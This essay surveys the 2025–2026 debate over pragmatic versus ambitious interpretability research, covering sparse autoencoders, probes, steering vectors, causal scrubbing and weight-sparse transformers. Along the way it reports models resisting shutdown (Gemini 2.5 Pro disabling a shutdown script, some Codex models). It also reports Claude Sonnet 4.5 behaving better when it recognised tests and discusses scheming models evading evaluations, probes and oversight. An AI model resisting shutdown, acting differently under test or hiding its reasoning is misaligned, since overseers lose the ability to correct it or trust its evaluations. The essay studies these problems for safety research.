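# Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability: the debate after Google DeepMind's 2025 change of direction

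## Why Google DeepMind stopped aiming at full reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal computation. Researchers mostly study large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets a model's weights, the strengths of its connections. When the model processes an input, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's. Nobody writes the rules a model follows, so a person can have all its weights and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

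Researchers search the activations for features, patterns that stand for something a person can name, such as French text. A circuit is the connected part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means replacing its activity with a neutral value and watching what changes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. Researchers have to choose a concept before they can build a probe or steering vector, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and people work out afterwards what those features stand for.

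Much of this work pursued ambitious interpretability, the goal of reading a whole network the way an engineer reads a program. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the historical agenda at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as splitting the network into interpretable components and then describing how they interact to produce behaviour. In principle, researchers could then check a model for deception directly.

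On 1 December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of full reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, and seven colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They called their new approach pragmatic interpretability, which means working on safety-relevant problems, using the simplest method that works, and measuring progress on tasks. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of full understanding four days later.

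Nanda had been moving this way for a while. In July 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he described as boring and effective. The host, Wiblin, summarised the change as a move from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one.

### From North Star to proxy task

Researchers using the pragmatic method first ask what would help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) go well. They then pick a "North Star", the team's name for a stepping stone towards that outcome. They can rarely study the North Star directly, because it usually concerns models that do not exist yet, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Google DeepMind advises researchers to choose a different task if success at this one would not make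 them believe they had come closer to the North Star.

In the team's own worked example, developers want to know how aligned a future model is, meaning how well its aims match what they intended. They can't measure this if the model behaves well only when tested, so the North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test. The proxy task is to find a current model that acts differently when tested and suppress that behaviour.

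The team acknowledges that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" will do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception altogether. A proxy task also doesn't have to be a conventional benchmark. In one study that the team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. This is about as close to a test of understanding as anyone has built, though the team notes that the colleagues had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do part of the task with a good search tool.

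Once the task is fixed, the rule is to try simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The team illustrates this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, hypothesised that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first. Gemini then complied every time, so they did not need to examine the network's internals. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

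The team still allows open-ended exploration, but within limits. It advises researchers to start in a setting that resembles future systems, which it thinks rules out toy models and tiny language models unless there is a convincing reason to use them. Researchers should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found. The confirmation should avoid interpretability vocabulary. "Steering with this vector makes the model blackmail more often" counts for more than a claim that some SAE feature seems to represent test awareness. If they find no such task, they should move on, or extend the time limit once and check again.

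### Sonnet 4.5 and the pair of prompts

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. This result overstated the model's alignment, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action available when it recognised one.

A group led by Jack Lindsey dealt with this by steering. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the announcement, described the recipe. Record the activations on a prompt along the lines of "you're in a test", record them again on one that tells the model it is talking to a real user, and take the difference:

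*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real user)

Researchers subtracted a multiple of *v*, the test-awareness direction, from Sonnet 4.5's activations while it worked through Anthropic's alignment tests. With that direction partly removed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Test awareness had made the evaluation unreliable, and the researchers could partly fix it because they knew how to work with a model's internals.

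The Google DeepMind team was struck by how little the repair required. The best vector came from a single contrastive pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although the field had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts like this one. The team admits that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to help. The repair also did not require a deep understanding of what was going on inside Sonnet.

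The main worry about the 8% figure, which Google DeepMind raises in a footnote, is that the steering may have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. Sonnet 4.5 might never misbehave in real use, and the vector might happen to contain some misalignment-related concept. The team doubts that this happened but calls it an important confounder to check. The check looks hard, because several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Either those vectors suppressed the mentions without removing the awareness, or the vector that produced the bad behaviour had some additional effect. The team also regards present alignment tests as highly contrived, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in deployment.

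The steering project is also an awkward example of the method it is used to promote. It began with someone wondering what would happen if you steered the model towards thinking it was deployed, not with a North Star and a proxy task. The post acknowledges that Lindsey told the team he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. It attributes this to his group's unusually good taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. That may be right, but the project is still stronger evidence for the claim that simple methods can succeed than for the two-week limit.

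### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The case against ambitious interpretability rests more heavily on the team's own experience with SAEs, which took up most of its 2024. An SAE takes an activation *x*, computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature in its learned set, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

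Here *b* is a constant offset. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, the distance between *x* and *x̂*, plus a penalty for the number of active features. Researchers compared SAEs by how low an error each reached at a given sparsity. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic. The team lowered the error, but then found that it could not say what an improvement short of zero meant or how much it was worth.

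In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an experiment that tested SAEs on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages to a chatbot. They expected SAEs to help with generalising to unfamiliar data, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should have less room to fit accidental patterns in the training set than one that uses the entire activation.

The researchers read activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers made others innocuous by changing the task, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar set of 3,850 examples drew on other sources and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

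Ordinary linear probes scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using around 20 features could, and they handled new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse than linear probes on the unfamiliar set, where they had been expected to do better. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation. This barely lowered the score on the training data but lowered it by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set (0.039 with the retrained SAE), which suggests that the SAE was losing relevant information.

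Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of cleaner concepts. The probe also scored above 0.999, so the experiment could show SAEs doing worse but left almost no room for them to do better.

Smith and colleagues cut back fundamental SAE research because the scarcity of successes worried them more than any one failure. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets, under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help: scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifted distributions. The probes occasionally beat ordinary methods, but adding them to a toolkit of those methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that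 reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Other groups got negative results on steering and on unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a model.

SAEs did prove useful for discovery. While building the dataset, the team noticed that one of the features best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark feature, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this flaw and others before the final comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from what the SAEs had revealed. Simpler methods might have caught the problem too, since Kantamneni and Engels found comparable flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. SAEs also turned up features that track whether a model knows facts about a named person or thing, which nobody had been looking for. In his talk, Nanda said that SAEs are "actually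 pretty great" for generating hypotheses when you don't know what is happening in a model, but that they do worse than probes and steering vectors when you already know the concept you want to detect or manipulate.

The second half of that verdict is open to dispute. Smith and colleagues themselves cite an Anthropic study in which SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, and the December post mentions a study in which SAEs were better at spotting personal information, though worse on the English-only data. Steering results depend heavily on which of the many thousands of features a researcher picks. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. If that holds up, some of the poor steering results may be due more to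 bad selection than to the features themselves. A well-chosen feature would still have to outperform a vector made from just two prompts.

### Reasons to doubt that the full goal is reachable

Disappointing tools could in principle improve. The team's doubts go further, to properties of the models.

One reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate these patterns. The team singles out superposition across layers, where no single layer contains the whole feature. It also reports that the SAEs' reconstruction error shows no sign of going away. A larger SAE captures new concepts that were in a smaller one's error, so the error is at least partly real content that the explanation missed.

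Self-repair undermines the experiments used to confirm a circuit. When researchers ablate one component, others can compensate, so the model's output barely changes. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the ablation alone whether a small effect means that the component was unimportant or that others compensated for its loss.

The way people now use models also makes full reverse-engineering harder. Most circuit methods analyse the single pass through the network that produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent also calls tools and reacts to the results. Each token is sampled at random and affects everything that follows. *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, a companion post from Google DeepMind, explains that a circuit would need one node for the model producing the word "wait" and another for that word having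 appeared earlier in its reasoning, with a random step in between. If researchers resample from some point, they often get an entirely different train of thought. If they edit the text by hand, they may put the model in a state it would never have reached otherwise. The team calls the problem tractable, and has supervised work that gives a coarser explanation than reverse-engineering would, by treating each sentence of the reasoning as a step and measuring how much it shifts the final answer.

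Building models that are easier to interpret from the start, such as weight-sparse transformers, could avoid these problems. The team acknowledges progress on this approach but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

These points reflect a view that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. On this view, the field's successes all came from the legible part. The team says its decision does not depend on this view, but the view does explain why stopping at partial understanding seems reasonable to them.

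### How far the claim goes

The Google DeepMind team answers the objection that this is just giving up with "Maybe?", and concedes that in a strictly technical sense it is. But the recommendation is milder than the headlines about a pivot suggest, because the team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says it should continue. It argues that the next researcher to join the field is more likely to make a difference by working on a safety-relevant proxy task on a modern model. Team members disagree about how much undirected basic science the field should keep.

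A claim about the margin depends on what everyone else is doing, and the team's case is weaker here. It believes that curiosity-driven work is over-represented because researchers enjoy it, but finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. The team also wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years and gives special weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years, though it argues that quick feedback would be worth having even if AGI were twenty years off.

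The more contentious demand is that ambitious work should be judged, like everything else, by what it achieves on tasks. Under that rule, a complicated method that came out of reverse-engineering would be welcome if it demonstrably worked, but a lower reconstruction error or a more complete circuit diagram would not count until someone put it to use.

Some critics thought the change came late. In a comment under the post, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thanked Nanda for changing course in public, since most people do it quietly, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 research agenda, and he blamed its long dominance on a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah, a founder of the field. His scepticism was on record, which gives his claim some support. But doubting that anyone would reverse-engineer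 a frontier model is a much broader forecast than predicting that SAE probes would do worse than linear ones on unfamiliar data, a result that surprised the people who ran the experiment.

### Since the announcement

The team continued to release SAEs for other people to use, which fits the view that SAEs are good for exploring. Later in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders are related tools that imitate what a layer computes, which makes them useful for tracing circuits. Some of the SAEs have up to a million features. Producing the collection meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, according to team figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Google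 DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* nevertheless repeats that fundamental research on such tools is a low priority.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the idea of superposition, challenged one of the premises by arguing that the field had misread its founding evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda publicly objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. If Cammarata is right, the team would lose superposition as a reason for pessimism, but self-repair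 and the trouble with long, randomly sampled reasoning would remain.

Anthropic has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that his team had shifted its priorities substantially over the past year, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons differ somewhat from Nanda's. One is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading the chain of thought reveals less and monitoring the activations becomes more urgent. Another is that models have been involved in incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team is still doing some basic science on how models think and generalise.

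## The argument for full understanding, and the objections to it

Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 5 December 2025. Gao (2025) grants that less ambitious work can deliver value sooner, but gives two reasons for still trying to understand networks fully. In the comments, he wrote that the post was his personal opinion and might not match the views of OpenAI's interpretability team.

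### What outside tests can miss

Gao compares the gain from understanding to a programmer's switch from print statements to a debugger. Print statements report values while a program runs, so each experiment gives the programmer only a little information, and the picture that builds up can be confusing or wrong. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program and look around, and may find several mistaken assumptions at once. Researchers who test a model only from outside are like the programmer using print statements. Gao's example is scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A schemer and an honest model might behave identically on every test that researchers think of, in which case researchers couldn't distinguish them by running more tests of the same kind.

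Google DeepMind's own safety researchers concede much of this. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that alignment evaluations that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seem very intractable. Their team has built tests that give a model the chance to commit sabotage in real situations from deployment. They guess these tests might catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.

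Google DeepMind's interpretability team nevertheless doubts that looking inside a model is the more rigorous way to find out. The team used to believe this, but now thinks that internal and external evidence can both mislead. It solved its shutdown puzzle by reading Gemini's written reasoning. This is a weak test of Gao's premise, though, because Gemini wrote down its confusion, and a scheming model would have a reason not to write down its scheming.

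Gao's other reason is that researchers who don't know why an alignment technique works can't tell when it will fail on future models. He likens using a technique without that knowledge to repairing broken software by toggling vaguely relevant settings until it runs again. He writes that many pragmatic techniques will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

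The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the argument for full understanding, because nobody could say for certain whether the steering vector had itself caused some of the misbehaviour. An account of what the vector did inside the network would settle that. The next team could also use it to work out what to check before trying the same method on a different model.

Google DeepMind had already considered the possibility that AGI will look very different from language models. The team wrote that anyone who expects this should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work, and that much of what interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer well either. The team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones. Shah and Farquhar likewise think progress on aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over to systems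 that can substantially accelerate AI research. These forecasts cover the next systems, but not the later ones that those systems might help to build. For the later systems, the forecasts don't seem to me to answer Gao's worry about techniques that nobody understands.

### Two ways to score an explanation

Pragmatists object that ambitious researchers have no reliable way to tell whether they are making progress. The Google DeepMind team wrote, "Basic science without clear milestones feels like fumbling in the dark." Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability has it. He has no watertight definition of full understanding, but he points out that researchers have measured very rapid progress in models' capabilities without having a good definition of AGI.

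One of his measures concerns features. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature activates, such as "text in French". They then use the explanation alone to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text, and put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. If *L*(*a*) is the model's prediction error with its own activations and *L*(*ã*) is its error with the simulated ones, a good set of explanations keeps this difference close to zero:

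*L*(*ã*) − *L*(*a*)

Even a much easier substitution than the one in Gao's test makes a language model much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s reconstruction of them usually reduced the model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, even with the best SAEs of the time. The estimate extrapolates from the usual relation between computing power and prediction error. He also thinks many people miss the size of the loss because papers report it on a linear scale, where a rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes improvements that took far more computing power. Gao's test is harder because researchers work only from a written explanation, while an SAE works from the real activations, so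 any errors in the explanation add to errors in the features.

His measure for circuits relies on causal scrubbing, a test that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed. Researchers start with a precise hypothesis about which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what information each part carries. The hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose the researchers claim that one activation records only whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and that the model uses it to predict "is" or "are". The model should then still predict "are" after "The keys on the table" when they replace that activation with the one from "The dogs by the gate". For any part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, they use the activation from a random input. They make all these swaps together, over many inputs, and measure how well the model still performs. If the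 activation in the example also carried the meaning of the noun, and the model relied on that, performance would drop.

This is a strict test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. A circuit can fail the test because something outside it mattered, or because a part inside it does something other than what the researchers thought. Gao's own team uses a weaker check, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. That check does not test the researchers' interpretation of the parts inside it.

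According to Gao, every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can devise. He sees this as a strength of the measures, because nobody is about to exhaust them. Researchers can make progress on weaker measures and then move to stronger ones, replacing each as they find its flaws. The obstacle is partly social. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed a lax one, so researchers have little reason to write a paper about it. Gao wants the field to value rigour much more highly.

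I think he is right about the headroom, but researchers can't use a measure to compare two methods if every method scores zero on it. They have to get all their day-to-day feedback from the weaker measures. That feedback is useful only if methods that do well on the weaker measures eventually start to score above zero on the strong ones, and so far no method has.

Google DeepMind would want to see a practical benefit on a task before counting an improvement on either measure as progress. The team couldn't say how much an improvement in the SAEs' reconstruction error was worth, and the same problem applies to Gao's measures. An explanation that preserves 60% of a model's performance could still miss deception in the other 40%. His measures do improve on reconstruction error in one respect, because simulated activations have to come from an explanation that a person can read, whereas an SAE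 can reach a lower error without anyone understanding its features.

The two standards are also closer than they sound. Google DeepMind accepts tasks that are purely about understanding, and says that the task for an explanatory project can be a falsifiable prediction. One of its examples is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should bypass the model's refusals. Causal scrubbing also tests predictions, but by the team's standards it lacks a link to a safety goal and an outcome that someone outside interpretability would recognise.

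A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises the opposite worry about judging by tasks. It predicts that when researchers try to judge work both by the understanding it produces and by improvement on a chosen metric, the metric will take priority. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, but it competes with methods that don't require that effort. A project then survives if it outperforms the simpler method, whether or not anyone has learned something about the model. The post has little evidence that this is happening, but it could have happened in the harmful-intent experiment, because the SAEs' score didn't reflect their usefulness in exposing flaws in the dataset.

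### Can anyone understand a whole network?

One commenter under Gao's post asked what full understanding would consist of, and suggested it might mean that a particular person could answer any question about the AI without delegating it to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because models absorb more detail about the world than one person can hold.

Gao's side could reply that the person only needs to answer one question at a time, whatever it is, and has plenty of time to study the relevant detail. The commenter doesn't think this helps, because to answer perfectly, the person still has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which again means accounting for all the detail.

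The remaining option is to settle for good heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof but are more robust than anything pragmatic methods offer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it looks hard in practice as well as in theory, because of self-repair and "negative heads" that work against the answer the rest of the network promotes. The commenter also doesn't see why ambitious researchers call this goal ambitious rather than pragmatic, if it is all they are after.

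The point about hidden structure seems to me the most damaging, because Gao's example is concluding that a model is not scheming. That is a claim about every part of the model, so one overlooked part could make it false. I'm less convinced by the complaint about the name, because a researcher who scores explanations by faithfulness will pick different projects from one who scores them by performance on tasks, even if neither expects a proof. But the debugger comparison does suggest a more modest goal than Gao's definition, since programmers often fix bugs in large programs without understanding the whole program. The commenter noticed this too, and thinks a vision for debugging would look quite different.

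Another commenter, a mathematician, wondered whether explanations might only be local. Researchers might cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still find no explanation that holds everywhere. That could be enough for safety if the regions covered all of that data, but it is hard to know which inputs are relevant before a model has misbehaved on one.

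Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. He plans to work up from small models in stages. If researchers had an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, they would learn a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. They might find motifs that recur across models and use them to make their methods more efficient, so a technique that can never scale to a frontier model could still be essential along the way. He doesn't tie the programme to one technique, and also lists Anthropic's circuit tracing, which gives up some rigour to reach frontier models, and singular learning theory, which might explain how models generalise. Google DeepMind advises against starting with models as small as GPT-1 because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. Nobody has yet made an interpretable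 GPT-1, so neither side has a case that settles the disagreement.

### Training against the signal

Another commenter made an argument for ambitious work that I find better than either of Gao's. Many pragmatic approaches to safety amount to finding a signal of bad behaviour and then optimising against it. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deception and trains the model until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have become honest, or it may now represent its deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Developers can slow this down, for instance by using the probe only to choose between training methods and not in the training itself. But the more they rely on the signal, the less informative it becomes, which limits its usefulness.

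The commenter expects the ceiling to be much higher for ambitious work. Developers who understood what had gone wrong could correct the cause, so they wouldn't have to keep pushing the signal down. A fuller understanding might also be harder for a model to evade under the same pressure, though this is conjecture. A third commenter thinks the problem is worse, since a model might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to oversee. Encryption would be a serious problem for ambitious researchers too. A model that uses its encrypted thoughts must be able to decode them, so a complete account of the network would include the decoding step, but a partial account could easily miss it.

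The argument does not apply to much pragmatic work, at least for now. Shah and Farquhar report that the interpretability team's probes help to catch misuse of Gemini. In that setting, the people trying to evade detection are users, and nobody needs to train the model against the probe. Their group does take the danger seriously in a related area, and has developed a framework for judging when developers can optimise a model's chain of thought without making it much harder to read.

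The commenter who raised the ceiling also argued that there may be time to reach full understanding, partly because AI could do much of the work. In their view, an agenda is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited today. Shah and Farquhar describe an early form of such labour, agents that compare versions of a model and quickly tell researchers how a safety technique has changed its behaviour. Several alignment projects have already used these agents, but for pragmatic work. Agents do best when they can tell whether an attempt was an improvement, and they can't tell from a test on which every attempt scores zero.

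### The separate case for basic science

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the pragmatic turn in the comments under Google DeepMind's post, and his objection doesn't depend on anyone ever fully reverse-engineering a network. He was sceptical of the post's emphasis on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years. He thinks this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, which open-ended curiosity often drives. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and might never have done so if they had considered only plans that would work within a decade.

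Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Ngo, and they discussed their differences in a long thread. Ngo distinguished "engineering-type" attempts to make models more aligned from "science-type" attempts. Science-type work could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it has. He put ambitious interpretability in this group. Pragmatic interpretability is engineering in name, but he feared that in practice it might become a third activity, gathering evidence to persuade politicians and the leaders of AI companies. A project to stop models from acting differently under test could be either engineering or evidence-gathering.

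Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, which in this sense includes a great deal of ordinary academic science. He thinks work such as monitoring chains of thought could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could know beforehand that it would. Ngo didn't deny that engineering might reduce the risk, but said this would involve getting lucky. He added that engineering can also do harm, and that he couldn't tell whether much of it was good or bad even in expectation. Shah granted that any part of the safety community has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thinks the expected effect of the whole community is substantially positive.

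Shah and Ngo mostly disagree about how the world responds to incremental safety work, and very little of the thread is about interpretability methods. Shah's view fits with what he told Wiblin in an interview recorded on 4 December 2025, where he described catastrophic misalignment as plausible but unlikely and expected people to see problems coming. If he is right, there will be time to iterate. Ngo's position is harder to explain this way, because he also puts the chance of doom below 50%. This surprised Shah, who reasoned that if success is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless, many ordinary improvements should shift the odds. I think Shah's argument is the stronger one about engineering in general. But Ngo's original complaint was about choosing science by its theory of change, and it doesn't follow from Shah's argument that researchers can identify the most valuable science that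 way.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a related argument through the history of the telescope. David Bau, who leads a lab that studies the internals of AI models, had been asked about Nanda's post at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, work that Bau calls "Pragmatic Glassmaking" and considers enormously valuable. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold, and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still fifty miles away. The senators saw the military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no military use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

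Bau thinks that AI has created a comparable moment, because people can now study a second example of intelligence and take it apart. He wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. But he thinks the most important work would use interpretability to improve human insight, for instance by teaching people things that only AI systems have learned.

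A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, but had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped that the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the written version to give more context. With that correction, Galileo looks a little more like the researchers whom Google DeepMind would encourage, since he had a question and a way of getting evidence about it, but he still had no practical goal. The story also doesn't show how often such curiosity leads to discoveries, because people don't give talks about those who looked and found nothing interesting.

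Another commenter under the Google DeepMind post asked whether curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress, and therefore of the present danger. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers had been trying to understand cognition, but that the rise of deep learning led the field to suspend that effort and pursue measurable performance instead. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

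Google DeepMind accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and that some fraction of the field should do it, but argues that researchers already do too much of it. The team thinks persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great. The team intends the two-week limit as a regular check, and a researcher can spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and the next two on another approach to it. The limit should be longer for slow work, such as designing new architectures.

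The team's best evidence that research driven by curiosity can also be checked is a project it supervised, by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin. They began with no task in mind. They wanted to find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' next-token predictions were mostly similar. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at backtracking too, which suggested that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

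The claim that curiosity-driven work is over-represented was about the field in December 2025 and may no longer be true. Shah and Farquhar believe that the team's change of direction has since had a significant influence on outside researchers. If so, the argument for moving one more person towards pragmatism is weaker than it was, though nobody has published a count that would show by how much.

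### What the two sides would fund

The two sides disagree much less about what people should do. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of Gao's post. Gao calls open-ended exploration immensely valuable but insists on empirical feedback, which is close to Google DeepMind's position. The commenter who thinks full understanding is unattainable likes most of the ambitious agendas and definitely wants them in the portfolio, partly because they seem more likely to apply to very different future systems. The one who warned about training against signals thinks pragmatic interpretability is great and only wants the field not to abandon the alternative entirely.

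Google DeepMind also wants ambitious work to continue, though its own effort remains pragmatic. Shah and Farquhar reported in July 2026 that its interpretability team still measures progress on proxy tasks, and that a key goal is to prepare for models whose chain of thought people can no longer monitor. Researchers choosing a project still face a disagreement over whether a more faithful explanation of a small model counts as progress before anyone has found a use for it. Gao says it does, while Google DeepMind would want to see a use first.

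## Sparse circuits as an alternative to sparse autoencoders

Gao's optimism about full understanding is based mostly on a result his team published three weeks earlier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For a few simple tasks, they could trace the circuit down to single neurons. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

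### Training with almost no connections

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model unchanged, but the OpenAI team changed the model itself. In an ordinary "dense" language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated computations. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, in the hope that it will be less tangled.

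The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

They then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit here consists of nodes, each as small as a single neuron, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. An optimiser learns an on/off switch for every node by minimising

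task error + *k* × (number of nodes left on)

where *k* sets how heavily each extra node counts. Every node that is switched off stays frozen at its average activation over the training text. The researchers usually stopped at an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

On average across the tasks, the circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges than circuits from a dense model that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers did the reverse and ablated only the circuit's few nodes, performance on the task fell severely.

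### Closing a string

A Python string has to close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark uses two neurons and one attention head. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It compares a "query" number at the current token with a "key" number at each earlier token, and copies a third number, the "value", most strongly from the tokens where the query and key match best.

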